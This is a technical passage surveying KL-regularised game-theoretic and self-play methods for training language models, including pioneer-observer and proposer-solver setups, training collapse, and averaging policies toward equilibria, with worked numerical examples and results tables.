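|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 85.6 | 55.4 |
| Step-DPO | GPT-4 locates the first wrong step | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| Step-DPO | Preference model | 87.5 | 56.2 |
| MPO | Preference model | 87.3 | 57.9 |
| OMPO | Preference model | 87.8 | 57.9 |

MPO and OMPO roughly matched the version of Step-DPO that relied on GPT-4 and the correct answers, though they needed only a model that can compare two solutions. The experiments do not show a clear benefit from optimism. OMPO beat MPO by 0.04 points on the dialogue scale after three iterations, and by about six problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K.

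### When the first comparison misleads

The train example shows how the choice of feedback can reverse what a policy learns. Asking loses the first comparison 80% of the time but wins the last one 75% of the time. For each comparison that counts, asking gains its win rate minus one half. The table uses β = 0.2, a reference policy that asks half the time, and fixed later turns.

| What counts at the first turn | Net gain from asking | Equilibrium probability of asking |
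|---|---|---|
| The final comparison | +0.25 | 0.78 |
| Both comparisons, added up | −0.30 + 0.25 = −0.05 | 0.44 |
| The first comparison only | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Three comparisons, the third like the second | −0.30 + 0.25 + 0.25 = +0.20 | 0.73 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy would always ask when the net gain is positive and never when it is negative. Summing over turns does not always discourage questions, because in a longer conversation the benefit of the answer counts again at each later turn. The result then depends on the conversation's length, which has no bearing on whether the question was good. The third row corresponds to the shortcut in MPO's practical version, where asking scores lower than not asking at any conversation length.

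Shani and colleagues argue for a single comparison at the end, using a clarifying question as an example. A rater who sees only the question cannot know how the user will respond or what the assistant will do with the response, so labels on intermediate turns can introduce what they call "destructive biases". In their similar sales example, asking too high a price looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a good strategy.

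Wu, Viano and colleagues reply, in effect, that a final comparison discards information. Feedback on each step identifies which steps were right and provides more data from the same conversations. They also argue that when two conversations end similarly, the one with better early turns deserves more credit. Their case is most convincing for mathematics, where a judge can often tell that a step is wrong without seeing the rest of the solution.

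The experiments cannot settle the disagreement because each group evaluated its policies the way it trained them. Shani and colleagues compared whole conversations, while Wu, Viano and colleagues averaged ratings of individual rounds. A policy that asks a useful question might win a comparison of whole conversations but get a lower average rating across rounds.

Step-wise feedback does not have to change the objective. A judge could predict the final winner after each turn, and the payoff for the turn could be the change in that prediction. The changes add up to the final result minus one half, whatever the intermediate predictions were. In the example, a good judge would raise the prediction from 0.50 to 0.75 as soon as the assistant asked, so asking would earn +0.25. This applies the potential-based shaping from the second section to two conversations. Poor predictions would slow learning,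 but the equilibrium would be the same as long as the last payoff used the real comparison.

### Zero-sum games in a shared conversation

In the shared game, both agents' actions determine the next state. Chen and colleagues assume that both agents see the state s, that each picks an action from a finite set at the same moment, and that agent 2's reward is the negative of agent 1's. With a KL penalty at each step, the value to agent 1 is

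V_h(s) = E Q_h(s, a1, a2) − β · KL(π1, π_ref,1) + β · KL(π2, π_ref,2)

Q_h(s, a1, a2) = r(s, a1, a2) + E V_{h+1}(s'),

where the divergences are between action distributions at s. Agent 1 maximises V and agent 2 minimises it. To find the equilibrium, one works backwards. At the last step, each state is a one-step game with a unique regularised equilibrium. The values of those games then become payoffs for the step before.

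Suppose that at the last step each agent chooses point X or point Y. Agent 1 earns 1 if both choose X, 0.5 if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. With uniform references and β = 0.5, agent 1 chooses X with probability 0.52 and agent 2 with probability 0.36. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.342, but the value of the state is 0.360 because agent 2 diverges further from its reference than agent 1. One step earlier, agent 1 decides whether to continue to this state or stop for a reward of 0.35. When the penalties have opposite signs, continuing is better, since 0.360 exceeds 0.35. If each agent's value included only its own penalty, continuing would have a value of 0.341 for agent 1, and stopping would be better.

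Chen and colleagues study how well an algorithm can find this equilibrium from a fixed dataset of n games. Their first algorithm, ROSE, fits Q by least squares at each step, starting from the last, and solves the resulting games exactly. The duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier guarantees for games without a penalty. Halving the gap takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The KL penalty speeds up learning here for the same reason as with single responses.

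Earlier offline methods lowered the estimated value of actions that were rare in the data, to keep the policy from exploiting errors in those estimates. ROSE does not need this correction, because the reference policy already gives those actions low probability. A second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces the exact solution with repeated self-play updates. The error of its final policy has a term that falls at the same 1/n rate, plus one that falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of self-play iterations.

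The assumption of finite actions holds for language models, but they have too many actions for anyone to solve the game exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and turns of 100 tokens, an agent has 10^500 possible turns. Treating each token as an action reduces the choice to 100,000 options per step, but a conversation then has thousands of steps.

The assumption of simultaneous moves is less of an obstacle. Some debates fit it because both sides write a statement before either reads the other's. When agents take turns, the same formulas apply if the waiting agent has only one action. Each state then needs just a soft maximum or a soft minimum, which has a closed form. The order of moves still affects the outcome. In the example, the value to agent 1 falls from 0.360 to 0.239 if agent 2 reads agent 1's choice before making its own.

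The assumption of a common state fails when agents have private instructions or hidden reasoning, since each has information the other cannot see. The data requirement is also hard to meet, because the dataset must cover the equilibrium and every way one agent could depart from it while the other does not. Ye and colleagues found such coverage unrealistic even for single responses, and a fixed collection of conversations is less likely still to contain an equilibrium policy's replies to every strategy an opponent might try.

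## Two agents with different roles: partners, and task-setters with solvers

In the last two sections, both agents did the same job and each tried to outdo the other. Researchers also train pairs of agents with different jobs. One agent may write a first answer for the other to build on, or problems for the other to solve. Either way, the first agent's text becomes part of the second agent's prompt, so it affects how much reward the second agent can earn and how far that agent must move from its reference to earn it.

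### A pioneer and an observer

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu et al., 2024) describes CORY, a method that trains two copies of a model as partners. One copy, the pioneer, reads the prompt x and writes an answer y1. The other, the observer, reads both x and y1 and writes its own answer y2. A reward function scores each answer, and both agents receive the sum of the two scores. The copies have separate parameters. They swap roles every five iterations so that either one can answer alone after training.

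Ma and colleagues' derivation charges each agent only for its own KL divergence:

J_pio = E ( r(x,y1) + r(x,y2) − β · Σ_t KL(π_pio(·|s_t), π_ref(·|s_t)) )

J_obs = E ( r(x,y1) + r(x,y2) − β · Σ_t KL(π_obs(·|s'_t), π_ref(·|s'_t)) ).

Here s_t contains the prompt and the pioneer's tokens so far, while s'_t contains the prompt, all of y1, and the observer's tokens so far.

The shared reward changes only the pioneer's incentives. When the observer responds, y1 is already fixed, so r(x,y1) is a constant and the observer faces the ordinary single-model problem with a longer prompt. The pioneer gains from any answer that helps the observer, even a partly wrong one.

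CORY treats tokens as actions and trains each copy with PPO, without discounting. The divergence at s_t depends on the state but not on the token sampled there. If a program includes this divergence in the reward and treats it as a constant, the update at each token reflects only divergence at later tokens, and a one-token answer has no effective penalty. Using k1, the log-ratio of the sampled token, avoids this.

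### What the pioneer's objective leaves out

Suppose a developer wants the best pair, and so maximises the total reward minus both penalties. We can solve this problem backwards. After y1, the observer's optimal policy earns an expected reward R(y1) at a divergence of D(y1) nats from its reference. Its net contribution is R(y1) − β·D(y1), which is the soft maximum from the earlier sections. The best policy for the pioneer is then proportional to

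π_ref(y1|x) · exp( (r(x,y1) + R(y1) − β·D(y1)) / β ).

Under CORY's objective, the observer behaves in the same way, but the pioneer's best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y1|x) · exp( (r(x,y1) + R(y1)) / β ).

The two differ by a factor of exp(D(y1)), so CORY gives too much probability to answers that lead the observer to diverge more from its reference policy. As in the earlier leader-follower game, the log-odds of two answers shift by the difference in the observer's divergence.

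For example, suppose β = 0.2 and the pioneer chooses between two answers that are equally likely under its reference. Neither answer earns any reward itself, but the observer earns 1 if it succeeds.

| | After the more helpful answer | After the less helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's success rate under its reference | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Success rate under its optimal policy | 0.999 | 0.993 |
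| Divergence from its reference (nats) | 0.101 | 0.653 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.979 | 0.863 |

The joint optimum gives the more helpful answer a probability of 0.64. CORY's objective gives it only 0.51, because the trained observer nearly always succeeds anyway and the pioneer's objective does not include the extra 0.55 nats. The value of the joint objective falls from 0.929 to 0.922.

At β = 1, the two probabilities are closer, at 0.58 and 0.56. As β approaches zero, they tend to 0.643 and 0.5. The first limit is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), the probability that the pioneer gave the helpful answer, given that the observer succeeded, when both agents follow their references. The loss in the objective is β times a divergence, so it disappears in this limit, but the pioneer has then learned nothing about being helpful.

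A developer can correct the omission by subtracting β·log( π_obs(y2|x,y1) / π_ref(y2|x,y1) ) from the pioneer's reward. The correction matters most for pairs of agents that will work together after training. Ma and colleagues want a model that answers alone, so they use a helpful pioneer only to train it.

### How well CORY worked

The experiments date from 2024 and use small models. In the first, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) continued the opening words of film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. Each run had 100 iterations of 256 prompts, with β = 0.3. The ablations were as follows.

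| Version | Reward | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one model | About the same as CORY | More than twice CORY's |
| PPO, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Quickly reaches its maximum | Keeps rising |
| CORY without transfer: the observer does not see y1 | Unstable | Higher than CORY's |
| CORY without role swaps | Good for both agents | Much higher than CORY's, though lower for the observer than for the pioneer |

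The PPO model's text had collapsed into strings such as "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous". CORY's continuations were closer to sentences, though often ungrammatical.

The GPT-2 XL run suggests that CORY's advantage does not come just from training twice as many parameters. The other ablations are harder to interpret. Without transfer, the pioneer cannot affect the observer's answer, so adding that answer's score to the pioneer's reward only adds noise. That noise could make this version do worse, whether or not seeing a partner's answer helps. Without swaps, the observer's lower divergence is expected from the example above, since its reference is also given the pioneer's answer and needs less adjustment.

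Ma and colleagues also gave each agent a reward equal to its own score plus λ times its partner's, with λ from −5 to 5. Rewards were much lower when λ was negative, which is unsurprising because the pioneer then gains when the observer fails. They did not test λ = 0, where each agent receives only its own score, so it remains unclear whether sharing the reward helps.

The second experiment trained a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K word problems, with β = 0.01. PPO's reward peaked after about 50 iterations and then fell, while CORY's reward was steadier and its KL divergence was lower. The CORY model solved 18% of the test problems on the first try, far fewer than the newer model of similar size in the previous section.

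CORY was stable at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, while PPO collapsed at the higher rate. At four values of β between 0.00001 and 0.01, CORY also reached better combinations of reward and divergence. These results, from three random seeds, are reasonable evidence that CORY makes PPO more stable on small models. However, CORY needs about twice as much computation as PPO, and the experiments do not include a comparison with PPO given the same amount.

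### When one agent chooses the prompts

The pioneer adds to a prompt that someone else wrote. An agent can also write the prompt itself. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call this open-ended RLHF, and their method eva. A creator with policy π_φ(x) writes prompts, and a solver with policy π_θ(y|x) answers them. Their general objective is

max over φ and θ of E r(x,y) − β · KL(π_φ, p_ref) − β · E_x KL(π_θ(·|x), π_ref(·|x)),

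where x comes from π_φ, y comes from π_θ, and p_ref is an idealised distribution over all the tasks that a model might meet.

In this form, unlike in CORY, the first agent's objective includes the penalty for the second agent's divergence, because the last term averages over the creator's prompts. Once the solver is optimal, however, each prompt contributes β log Z(x) to the objective, so the best creator has π_φ(x) proportional to p_ref(x)·Z(x) and prefers prompts where high rewards are easy to get. Its choice also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. With β = 0.2, adding 1 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the solver's policy unchanged but makes that prompt 148 times as likely relative to the others.

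Ye and colleagues instead set up a game in which the creator seeks prompts with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward of the optimal policy and that of the current solver. Regret is a difference between rewards on the same prompt, so the zero point cancels. As a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, the game is

creator: φ maximises E_x ( E_{π*} r(x,y) − E_{π_θ(φ)} r(x,y) )

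solver: θ(φ) maximises E_x ( E r(x,y) − β · KL(π_θ(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) ),

where x comes from π_φ in both lines and π* is the optimal policy. If the solver could reach π* at every prompt, regret would be zero everywhere and the creator would have nothing to choose between. The game is useful because a real solver is still learning and has limited capacity.

The KL penalty regularises only the solver. In the experiments, it applies when the solver trains with DPO, at β = 0.05, but not with SimPO or ORPO, two of the other algorithms, which have no reference model. The creator's divergence from p_ref cannot be computed, so eva keeps its prompts near the original ones through how it builds them. The solver writes six responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and eva uses the gap between the best and worst scores as a proxy for regret. It then samples a quarter of the prompts, favouring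 those with large gaps, and a language model rewrites each in several ways, for instance by adding a constraint. The next training set contains 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.

A prompt that is too easy or too hard tends to have a small gap because all six responses score about the same. But the gap is also large where the reward model is erratic. Ye and colleagues hold the reward model fixed and acknowledge that new prompts may be unlike those it was trained on.

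### From a fixed average to a moving one

Ordinary RLHF averages over a fixed collection of prompts. With a creator, the solver at iteration t trains on a collection D_t that depends on how the previous solver performed, so the average reward during training no longer measures progress. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy, and a solver gets 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones right. Its average reward is 0.68. After training, it gets 90% and 40% right, but the creator has made 80% of the prompts hard. The average falls to 0.50 even though the solver has improved on both kinds. To measure improvement, a developer has to keep a separate, fixed set of prompts.

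The moving average can also change what the solver learns. Prompts share the model's limited capacity, so the creator's choices affect which ones the model handles well. The solver's update treats D_t as fixed, just as a self-play update treats the opponent as fixed, so it ignores its own effect on later prompts.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-IT on 10,000 prompts per round. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, where the model scored 41.3% before training.

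| Algorithm | After one round | Second round, eva's prompts | Second round, new prompts, mostly by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since both include a second round of training, and eva's advantage there ranges from 0.3 to 6.1 points. With DPO, reusing high-gap prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3%, and rewriting prompts chosen at random gave 57.5%, so both selection and rewriting seem to help. The gain was much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where eva raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 55.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K did not improve. Even so, the Arena-Hard results show that rewritten prompts can replace a second batch of prompts from people with little or no loss in performance.

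### Training the task-setter

In eva, the creator is a prompted model and does not learn. Other systems train the task-setter, usually called a proposer, by reinforcement learning. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, start with nothing but a topic, such as algebra word problems. One model writes a question and then, with a different prompt, answers it several times. Each role maximises its own expected reward:

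solver: E R_S(x,y), proposer: E R_P(x,y),

with x from the proposer and y from the solver.

For arithmetic and algebra, an answer earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The question earns 1 if some of the answers agree but not all, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. For programming, the proposer also writes unit tests, and its question earns 1 if the solution passes some of them but not all.

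Over three runs, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. But a run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, so learning to format answers properly accounted for much of the gain on equations.

Majority voting can reinforce a wrong answer. If ten of sixteen answers agree on something false and the other six are right, training makes the false answer more common. Once all sixteen agree, the solver's reward is at its maximum and the answer no longer improves.

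### When training collapses

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection against this failure comes from the reward and how much from filtering the tasks. Their proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and their solver predicts the output. A gate admits a task to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward is either correctness or the share of its sixteen answers that agree. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, judged against either the true output or the proposer's own prediction.

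They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language whose expressions always give a single whole number. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training. Before training, its accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
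| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run improved with the gate and collapsed without it. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement soon agreed with itself almost completely but was almost always wrong. A solver rewarded for correct answers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how Python displays a number, so the reward carried little information.

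Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. That is convincing for Python, but the gate uses the Python interpreter, so the system still depends on an outside check. In the small language, a solver with a correct reward did not collapse even without the gate, because its tasks could not be ambiguous, but it did not clearly learn either. With 150 test questions, the margin of error is about eight points, which is larger than most of the differences between the stable runs.

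The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Its coefficient was 0.01, so a divergence of 30 nats would add a penalty of only 0.3, while increasing agreement from half the answers to all of them raises the reward by 0.5.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the proposer's reward used true outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, so answers agree sooner. But in the small language, the solver paired with that proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

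They then let a fraction of the rejected tasks through, using the agreement reward and a proposer judged by its own predictions. With 5% let through, the gap between agreement and correctness on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed (0.668 against 0.674). Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A wider average that included other kinds of test did not show this collapse, and was still slightly above its starting value at 40%.

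In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy fell to 0.48, compared with 0.69 when the gate stayed strict throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, where letting 5% through did no harm, and suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate does not guarantee continued progress. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the older ones.

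### Tasks that are valid but useless

A task can pass every check and still teach nothing worth learning. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, study this problem in theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks each proof. They want to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved one, a proposer writes an easier, related problem, and a solver attempts both. A third model, the guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is

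R = (1 − s) · g,

where s is the solver's success rate and g is the guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A messy problem with s = 1/8 and g = 0.2 therefore earns 0.175, and a clear one with s = 1/2 and g = 0.9 earns 0.45, provided that neither is among the easiest.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". The share of such problems rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the original set. The solver had more problems to train on but solved fewer of the original ones. Based on curves fitted to the training runs, the estimated eventual solve rate is 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point benefit is modest, given that Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

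Giving the proposer an unsolved problem to work from seems to matter more. Without either the problem or the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. A proposer that saw the unsolved problems but did not learn helped at first, but stopped helping once the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write.

The full method's eventual solve rate was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. Its 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts. However, the smaller model's total counts every problem it solved during training, when it made eight attempts per problem in each of about 200 rounds.

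The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. Under CISPO, a group-based method similar to GRPO, the solver's answers soon became nearly deterministic. It then solved each new problem either every time or never, and the proposer received no reward in either case. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training only on correct proofs of problems with a success rate of at most one half. They suggest that a KL penalty towards the base model could do the same in group-based methods. The penalty would then preserve the proposer's training signal as well as the solver's language.

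*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds protection against repetitive tasks. Its model, OPT-Zero, learns to turn practical problems, such as planning deliveries, into equations and code. The proposer earns nothing for a problem unless optimisation software can solve it, and earns more if the problem's variables and constraints interact in a non-trivial way. The program discards problems that the solver always or never gets right, limits how many can have the same structure, and shows the proposer varied examples from a store of earlier problems.

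The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for a model that began as Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward for the proposer | 76.7 |
| No proposer training | 75.1 |
| No store of earlier problems | 72.9 |
| No solver training | 69.1 |

The full method came close to StepORLM, a model trained on 50,000 annotated examples that scored 83.9%. Better tasks may not account for all of the 6.5 points gained from proposer training. The proposer writes the equations and code for each problem, and because it shares parameters with the solver, training it also trains the solver to write them.

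### Tokens, turns and shared parameters

The agents in each pair in this section act in turn. Of the trained agents, only CORY's pioneer both receives a reward for how its text affects the other agent's later score and learns a value for each partial response. Most of the methods give one score to a whole response, as in a bandit, even when the code computes the loss token by token.

| System | How it trains | Parameters | KL penalty |
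|---|---|---|---|
| CORY | By tokens, with PPO | Separate, with role swaps | Each agent's own, in the reward |
| eva | Solver as a bandit; creator not trained | Shared or separate | Solver only, depending on the algorithm |
| Chen and colleagues | Both as bandits | Shared | None in the stated objective |
| Pu and colleagues | Bandit rewards, token-level GRPO loss | Shared | In the loss, β = 0.01 |
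| Bailey and colleagues | Both as bandits | Separate copies of one model | None in the solver's objective |
| OPT-Zero | Bandit rewards, token-level GRPO loss | Shared, with roles trained alternately | In the objective |

Pu and colleagues use the low-variance estimator, k3, in the loss, so their penalty is on the reversed divergence described in the third section.

When the two roles share parameters, the penalty directly constrains only the role being trained, because the KL divergence is estimated on text the model has just sampled. While the model trains as a proposer, the penalty limits how far it moves from the reference on the proposer's prompts, but the same update also changes how it answers as a solver. The penalty doesn't measure that change until the model next trains as a solver. To keep both roles near the reference, a developer has to sample from both and penalise both at every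 update.

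## Averaging policies over the course of training

Training two competing policies produces thousands of policies, and the developer usually deploys the last one. Many game algorithms guarantee only that the average of all these policies is close to an equilibrium, so the last one may not be. The difference seldom matters when one model trains on a fixed objective, because later policies tend to score higher. In a game, the opponent also changes, so a policy can improve against its current opponent while getting worse against earlier ones.

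### Why low regret makes the average an equilibrium

The exploitability of a policy π is the most that any opponent can gain over an even split:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

It is zero only at an equilibrium. In a symmetric game it equals half the duality gap.

Regret compares a learner's results with those of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose that self-play produces the policies π_1, …, π_T. The learner wins half the time in every round, because it plays against itself. Its average regret is therefore

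regret / T = max over π of (1/T) Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2.

A policy's chance of beating an opponent is linear in the opponent's response probabilities, so the mean of P(π ≻ π_t) over the rounds is P(π ≻ π_avg), where π_avg gives each response its mean probability. With this substitution, the right-hand side becomes the exploitability of π_avg. If average regret falls towards zero, the average policy therefore approaches an equilibrium, whether or not the individual policies converge.

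With KL penalties of opposite sign, the opponent's penalty also enters the payoff, and KL divergence is convex, not linear. The exact relation is

mean of KL(π_t, π_ref) = KL(π_avg, π_ref) + mean of KL(π_t, π_avg).

The last term is never negative, so the average policy's KL from the reference is at most the mean KL of the individual policies. The penalised exploitability of π_avg is then at most the average regret. The gap between the two KLs can be large. Three policies that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively each have a KL of 1.10 nats from a uniform reference, but their average is uniform and has a KL of zero. Over T policies the gap is at most log T, or 7.6 nats for 2,000 checkpoints.

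The argument holds only when the agents' payoffs are opposed. In the earlier game without a penalty, partners earn 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. If both alternate between A and B in step, they earn 0.75 on average. Neither has any regret, because no fixed choice would have earned more than 0.5. But their average policies each choose A half the time, and an agent facing such a partner can raise its payoff from 0.375 to 0.5 by always choosing A.

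### Circling around the equilibrium

Fictitious play is the oldest algorithm of this kind. In each round, a player adopts the best response to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past policies. Munos and colleagues note that this mixture converges to an equilibrium in constant-sum games. The table shows fictitious play in rock–paper–scissors, starting with rock in the first round. When best responses tie, the player chooses the one it didn't just play.

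| Round | Current policy | Rock, paper, scissors in the average | Exploitability, current | Exploitability, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | Paper | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 6 | Scissors | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 12 | Paper | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| 120 | Paper | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The current policy never improves. Some response always beats it with certainty, and only the average settles.

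Gradual learning has the same problem. Under mirror descent without a penalty, each step multiplies the probability of a response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) and rescales. After T steps, the log-ratio of two responses has changed by

η · T · ( P(y ≻ π_avg) − P(y' ≻ π_avg) ).

If the policy cycles, this log-ratio stays bounded while T grows, so the difference in brackets must shrink towards zero. Every response then does equally well against the average policy, so that policy is the equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors.

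With steps of finite size, the circle slowly widens. At η = 0.5, a small deviation from the equilibrium takes about 44 steps to go round once, and by then it is 57% larger. The regret bound therefore assumes smaller steps in longer runs, and average regret then falls as 1/√T.

### Making the last policy converge

A KL penalty can turn the outward spiral into an inward one, because every step also moves the policy some way towards the reference.

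Taking a trial step before each real one also helps. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) evaluates how each response does against the policy produced by the trial step, then uses those results to take the real step from the original policy. The table shows how a small deviation changes at each step in rock–paper–scissors, with a uniform reference and η = 0.5.

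| Update | No penalty | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Grows by 1.0% | Shrinks by 3.9% |
| Extragradient | Shrinks by 1.0% | Shrinks by 6.1% |

With the penalty, 100 steps of mirror descent remove 98% of the deviation. But mirror descent spirals outwards again if the step size η exceeds about 2.1 at β = 0.1, or about 0.19 at β = 0.008.

Zhou and colleagues sort the main preference-game algorithms by which policy their guarantees cover. Here ε is the remaining exploitability in the game without a penalty.

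| Algorithm | Policy covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent, SPPO | Average | About 1/ε² updates |
| ONPO (optimistic mirror descent) | Average | About 1/ε updates |
| Nash-MD | Last | Distance to the penalised equilibrium falls as 1/T |
| INPO | Last | The same, if the policy stays near the reference |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Last | Distance shrinks by a constant factor per update |
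| EGPO | Last | The same, and about 1/ε updates without a penalty |

For EGPO, the factor is about 1 − ηβ. If the estimated win rates are noisy, the policy still approaches the equilibrium at that rate but stops at a distance proportional to the variance of the noise divided by ηβ², so halving β quadruples the remaining error. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a more general way to obtain such results, a reduction that converts guarantees about the average policy into guarantees about the last one.

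Most of these results assume the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. A neural network can't do this, because changing one probability changes others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves last-iterate convergence for self-play with more general policies, but only if β is above a threshold that depends on how the parameters affect the policy. The paper leaves open whether the threshold is necessary. In its experiments on a small artificial game, exploitability rose and fell during training for every baseline, including EGPO.

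Nash Prox adds a second KL penalty, towards a recent version of the policy. This makes each stage of training more stable without changing the equilibrium, because the extra penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. In practice, the recent version is a model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. Starting from Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with Online IPO, which is the same method without the second penalty, and 53.4% with Online DPO (both ±1.7 points). The comparison leaves out Nash-MD and EGPO, whose implementations would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per setting.

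### Four kinds of average

The regret argument uses an average of probabilities, but "the average policy" can also mean an average of log-probabilities, parameters or occupancy measures. If one checkpoint gives response A a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.50, the equally weighted average of the probabilities is 0.745.

| What is averaged | Probability of A | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
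| Probabilities | 0.745 | Fictitious play and regret bounds |
| Log-probabilities, then rescaling | 0.909 | Nash-MD's opponent |
| Parameters | Depends on the network | Nash-EMA and many shipped models |
| Occupancy measures | 0.745 for a single decision | Guarantees for several turns |

Averaging log-probabilities gives a geometric mean, which penalises any response that even one checkpoint rarely produces. In the fictitious-play run above, every response has probability zero in some round, so the geometric mean doesn't exist. The regret argument doesn't cover this average, because payoffs are linear in probabilities and not in their logarithms.

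Averaging parameters gives the geometric mean if each response has its own parameter, equal to its log-probability up to a constant. In a network, the result can differ from both checkpoints. Suppose the log-odds of A are the product of two weights. Weights of 2 and 2 give A a probability of 0.98, and so do weights of −2 and −2. Averaging the two sets gives weights of 0 and 0, and so a probability of 0.50. Checkpoints from one run are usually much closer together than this, and for very close checkpoints all four averages nearly agree.

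Developers usually average parameters with an exponential moving average (EMA), which after each update keeps most of the old average and adds a small share of the new parameters. With a decay of 0.999, the share is 0.1% and the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, whereas fictitious play weights every round equally. An EMA that covers too few updates can cycle with the policy, even when it averages probabilities. If a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors, changing every round, an EMA with a share of 10% settles into a cycle with an exploitability of 0.018. If the player keeps each choice for 100 rounds, the other two choices have almost no weight in the EMA by the end of those 100 rounds, and its exploitability is close to 0.5.

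### Averaging over several decisions

Averaging the action probabilities of several policies reproduces their mixture in the single-step setting, but in the multi-step setting, averaging them separately at each state can produce a policy that behaves differently from the mixture.

Suppose policy 1 always continues a conversation and then plays U, while policy 2 continues with probability 0.1 and then plays D. We can average them by tossing a fair coin before each conversation and letting the chosen policy handle all of it. The conversation then continues to U with probability 0.50 and to D with probability 0.05, so the probability of U given that the conversation continues is 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.91. Averaging the policies state by state instead gives U and D probability 0.5 each after continuing, because it weights the two policies equally there even though policy 2 continues only a tenth as often.

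| | Continue, then U | Continue, then D | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Averaging occupancy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Averaging state by state | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

If U earns 1, D earns 0 and stopping earns 0.5, the two policies earn 1 and 0.45. Their occupancy average earns the mean of these, 0.725, while the state-by-state average earns only 0.50. The regret argument carries over to occupancy measures because payoffs are linear in them, but payoffs are not linear in the separate probabilities at each state.

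The KL result also depends on how the policies are averaged. Suppose the reference continues half the time. Policy 1 always continues and then follows the reference. Policy 2 continues 10% of the time and then always writes a reply that has probability e^(−100) under the reference. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.7 and 10.4 nats, with a mean of 5.5. The occupancy average has a divergence of 4.8 nats, but the state-by-state average has a divergence of 27 nats because it writes the unlikely reply 27.5% of the time, compared with 10% for policy 2.

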